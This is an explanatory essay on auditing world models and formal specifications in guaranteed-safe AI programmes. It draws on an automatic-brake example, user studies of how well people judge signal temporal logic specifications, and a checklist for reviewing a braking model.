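An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes while the fallback can still reach a safe state. For the automatic brake, it must come before the gap gets too short. For the DNA screener that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, it must come before a laboratory makes a dangerous sequence, or at least before a pathogen gets out.

If the world model wrongly classifies a dangerous sequence as harmless, the first observation to contradict it might be an outbreak. Switching off the screening system then would not stop the disease from spreading. Limiting how long the system runs before engineers verify it again would not help much either, because a single wrong approval can cause an outbreak.

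A useful monitor for such a system would have to rely on what is known before the action. For example, it could reject any sequence that differs greatly from those used to test the model. Like a longer following distance, this has a drawback, since it would block a lot of harmless research on new sequences. It would also miss a small change that makes a familiar sequence dangerous. People have to find errors like that in the world model before the system uses it.

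## Auditing the model

Someone checking a world model for errors before the system goes into use needs to find out which variables the modellers left out, where each probability came from, where the model stops applying, and whether the proved property is the one people wanted. A program can check the proof, but it can't determine whether, for example, a list of road hazards is complete.

Auditors can easily forget to check the property. An automatic brake that stopped the car for every shadow would keep the required distance from the lead car, because braking too early only lengthens the gap, and the environment model doesn't include a car behind. The verifier would return "yes" even though drivers wouldn't want this brake.

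### What "auditable" means in each programme

The Verified AI agenda aims to explain the system's assumptions to an operator who shares control with it, so that the operator learns why the system may not meet its specification. For the automatic brake, the explanation might be a message that the gap is too short for the current speed. A driver can use this message, but it concerns one assumption that is failing now, and she can't tell from it whether the engineers forgot any others.

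Dalrymple and colleagues want experts, regulators and the public to be able to examine the model. Level 3 of their scale calls for models that human experts have "fully audited", but it gives no test for when an audit is full. They also want modellers to record where each part of the model applies and how uncertain it is. In other safety-critical industries, they write, developers must state every premise behind a safety claim, and regulators and the public can then challenge those premises. This standard is demanding because a member of the public who doubts the limit of 8 metres per second squared has to be able to find and understand it.

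At ARIA, Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving, so trust in the results would depend on the specifications and assumptions. Her 2026 thesis describes auditing as building justified confidence in these, using tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She wants a small team to be able to audit the work of a much larger number of agents. In its February 2025 call, ARIA offered £14.2m for such tools and the software behind them. It sought help with eliciting safety specifications from people with different backgrounds, writing models with AI assistants, editing scientific models, and revising a model after a counterexample.

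This aim is more practical than a full audit, but the experts would look mainly at what the software selects for them, so somebody also has to audit the selection.

### Sixty-two people check a robot's rules

All three programmes rely on people being able to find mistakes in a formal text or in an explanation of one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this for specifications, though not for world models. It first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

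They then recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from formal methods research groups. Participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game in which the blue team must bring a flag home while avoiding red players who never move. They also saw a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules such as "between steps 5 and 10, stay left of column 4". Participants had to decide whether every plan that follows the rules wins. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan satisfying it would lose. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

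Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33 per cent, but always answering "valid" would have averaged 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous mistake, which is to accept a faulty specification. They usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. An auditor who did the same could approve a braking model after considering only one ordinary stop.

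People who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods scored a little higher (correlation about 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An expert's confident approval is therefore weak evidence that a specification is correct.

Some participants saw their cases as formulas, others as indented English or decision trees. People preferred the English, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. This should worry ARIA because, under its call, it judges the new interfaces by reviews from the teams that use them, and people may like a tool that doesn't help them find errors. A better test would be to plant errors in a model and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors and nine real ones, about six real errors probably remain, provided the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

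A world model may be easier to audit than these specifications in one respect, since a traffic engineer can use her knowledge of brakes to judge a limit on braking without following a nested formula. But missing variables make it harder to audit, because they don't appear in the model, whereas the participants had everything they needed on the screen. Most participants were also new to formal methods, and the task was new to all of them. The rules for winning were exact, so software could have checked the specifications for the participants, while a real auditor has to compare a specification with intentions that nobody has fully written down.

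### Showing people examples

If people think of one good outcome and stop, making them work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested this with 55 participants and a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to the red players. Participants had only to answer whether a specification was valid or invalid. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes that obeyed the specification, either three winning routes to call it valid or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that the routes followed the rules.

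| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew no routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes took about twice as long. The overall figure of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent, because random guessing is now right 50 per cent of the time.

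When the group without checks judged invalid specifications, their wrong answers came with rule-abiding routes more often than their right answers did. The participants who answered wrongly had presumably found three routes that did win and concluded that every route wins. One participant described a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is much like how a verifier treats a nondeterministic environment. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and having software generate edge cases.

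Examples seem to help people who write specifications. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL formulas for dangerous driving situations, written with a tool that displays behaviours that fit a formula. The team had backgrounds in logic, but still found that the tool helped them refine their early attempts until the formulas meant what they intended. They were reporting their own experience, without a comparison group.

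People who can't write formulas can label examples instead. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2025), Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Seshia and colleagues infer a specification by asking a person whether a behaviour is acceptable or which of two is better. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner that drops every candidate formula inconsistent with a label. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels are enough to pick one formula out of a million. However, one mistaken label rules out the right formula, and the method can't find a formula that isn't among the candidates at the start.

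AI can also help with the writing. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students each did six tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They succeeded more often and worked faster with an AI tool. The study is small, and it provides little evidence about auditing because the students wrote specifications and did not review them. Their code also came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, and nobody can give an auditor such tests for a model of a road.

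### Models too long to read

The formulas in the two STL experiments had between 17 and 97 symbols, and the scenario program for the automatic brake has eleven lines. Eleven lines form only 55 pairs, so a careful reader can consider how the lines in each pair affect each other. The reader needs to do this because the line that requires a one-second gap also makes slow traffic more common.

As an example of what AI agents can now produce, Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A world model of that length would have about 128 million pairs of lines. Reading it once, at a minute per line, would take nearly seven working weeks, and agents could change it several times in the meantime. Ammann also wants software that can handle models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than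 today's.

One remedy is to build the model from modules that different experts can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for safety specifications, which AI would assemble from parts that people have checked. For the automatic brake, a traffic engineer could audit the model of drivers and an optics expert the model of the camera. But on a wet motorway the lead car throws up spray, which gets thicker as the following car gets closer. Spray wouldn't normally be part of a model of drivers, and the model of the camera may include only falling rain. Both modules could pass without either expert considering that driving close behind another car can blind the camera. Somebody has to audit the connections between modules too, and 100 modules form 4,950 possible pairs.

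ARIA's call also proposes letting people inspect sample trajectories, which are simulated runs from the model. An event that happens in 1 run out of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 random samples. Ordinary successful runs may also make a reviewer overconfident, as the drawn routes seem to have done. Hurley and colleagues propose showing runs that only narrowly satisfy the specification. Software can find these runs because STL can measure the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. An engineer who sees the gap shrink to 2.1 metres at motorway speed may decide that the specification is too weak.

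Counterexamples are better at breaking the habit of looking for one success, because each one shows a failure. But they mostly expose models that allow too much, and like samples, they can't reveal a missing variable. Engineers are also tempted to narrow the model whenever a crash looks unrealistic, and after 50 such changes the model may exclude something that really happens. Ammann wants the software to retrieve counterexamples so that the next round of proof search can use them. An auditor could use the same records to ask the engineers what evidence they had for ruling out each crash.

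The software in Ammann's plan would also keep a history of the model, including abandoned versions, so that people can see where a choice came from. These records are the most direct way to trace a probability. The auditor might learn that one figure came from a motorway survey and another was a language model's guess. But the records wouldn't correct a bad figure or include a variable that nobody considered. The history of a large model would also be too long to read in full, so the auditor could start with the figures that have the weakest sources and the most influence on the result.

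### A checklist for the braking model

Ammann adds that people who didn't produce a proof need a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. An auditor could easily skip this check. The checklist below includes it and applies to the first braking model, in which both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart. All figures in the checklist are invented.

| Question | Answer for the braking model |
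|---|---|
| Which variables are missing? | Low sun, fallen objects, cars that cut in and the car behind. The fixed reaction time also hides an assumption that the neural network always recognises the lead car. |
| Where does each number come from? | Nowhere, since this is an example. A manufacturer would need test records for its own brake and evidence about tyre grip for the lead car's limit. |
| How wrong can each number be? | If the others are right, the proof holds up to a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, lead-car braking of 11.7 m/s² and a following speed of 22.5 m/s. It also holds if the following car brakes at only 6.1 m/s². |
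| Where does the model stop applying? | On hills where the lead car can roll back, and whenever the following car is closing the gap before the lead car brakes, because the model gives both cars the same speed. |
| Is this the property people want? | Only in part. A brake that stops for shadows would pass, and so would one that causes crashes behind it. |
| Does the proof cover the car on sale? | Only if the network, controller and brakes still match the ones in the proof. A software update may require a new one. |

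The third answer is less reassuring than it looks because it changes only one number at a time. Suppose the brake takes 0.6 seconds to react, the following car travels at 21 metres per second and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, and the lead car brakes at 9 metres per second squared. Each figure is well within its own limit, but together they shrink the gap to about 0.2 metres. The auditor should therefore ask for a range for every number and a proof that covers all the ranges at once. If these four figures are the worst in their ranges, the car needs a starting gap of about 22 metres.
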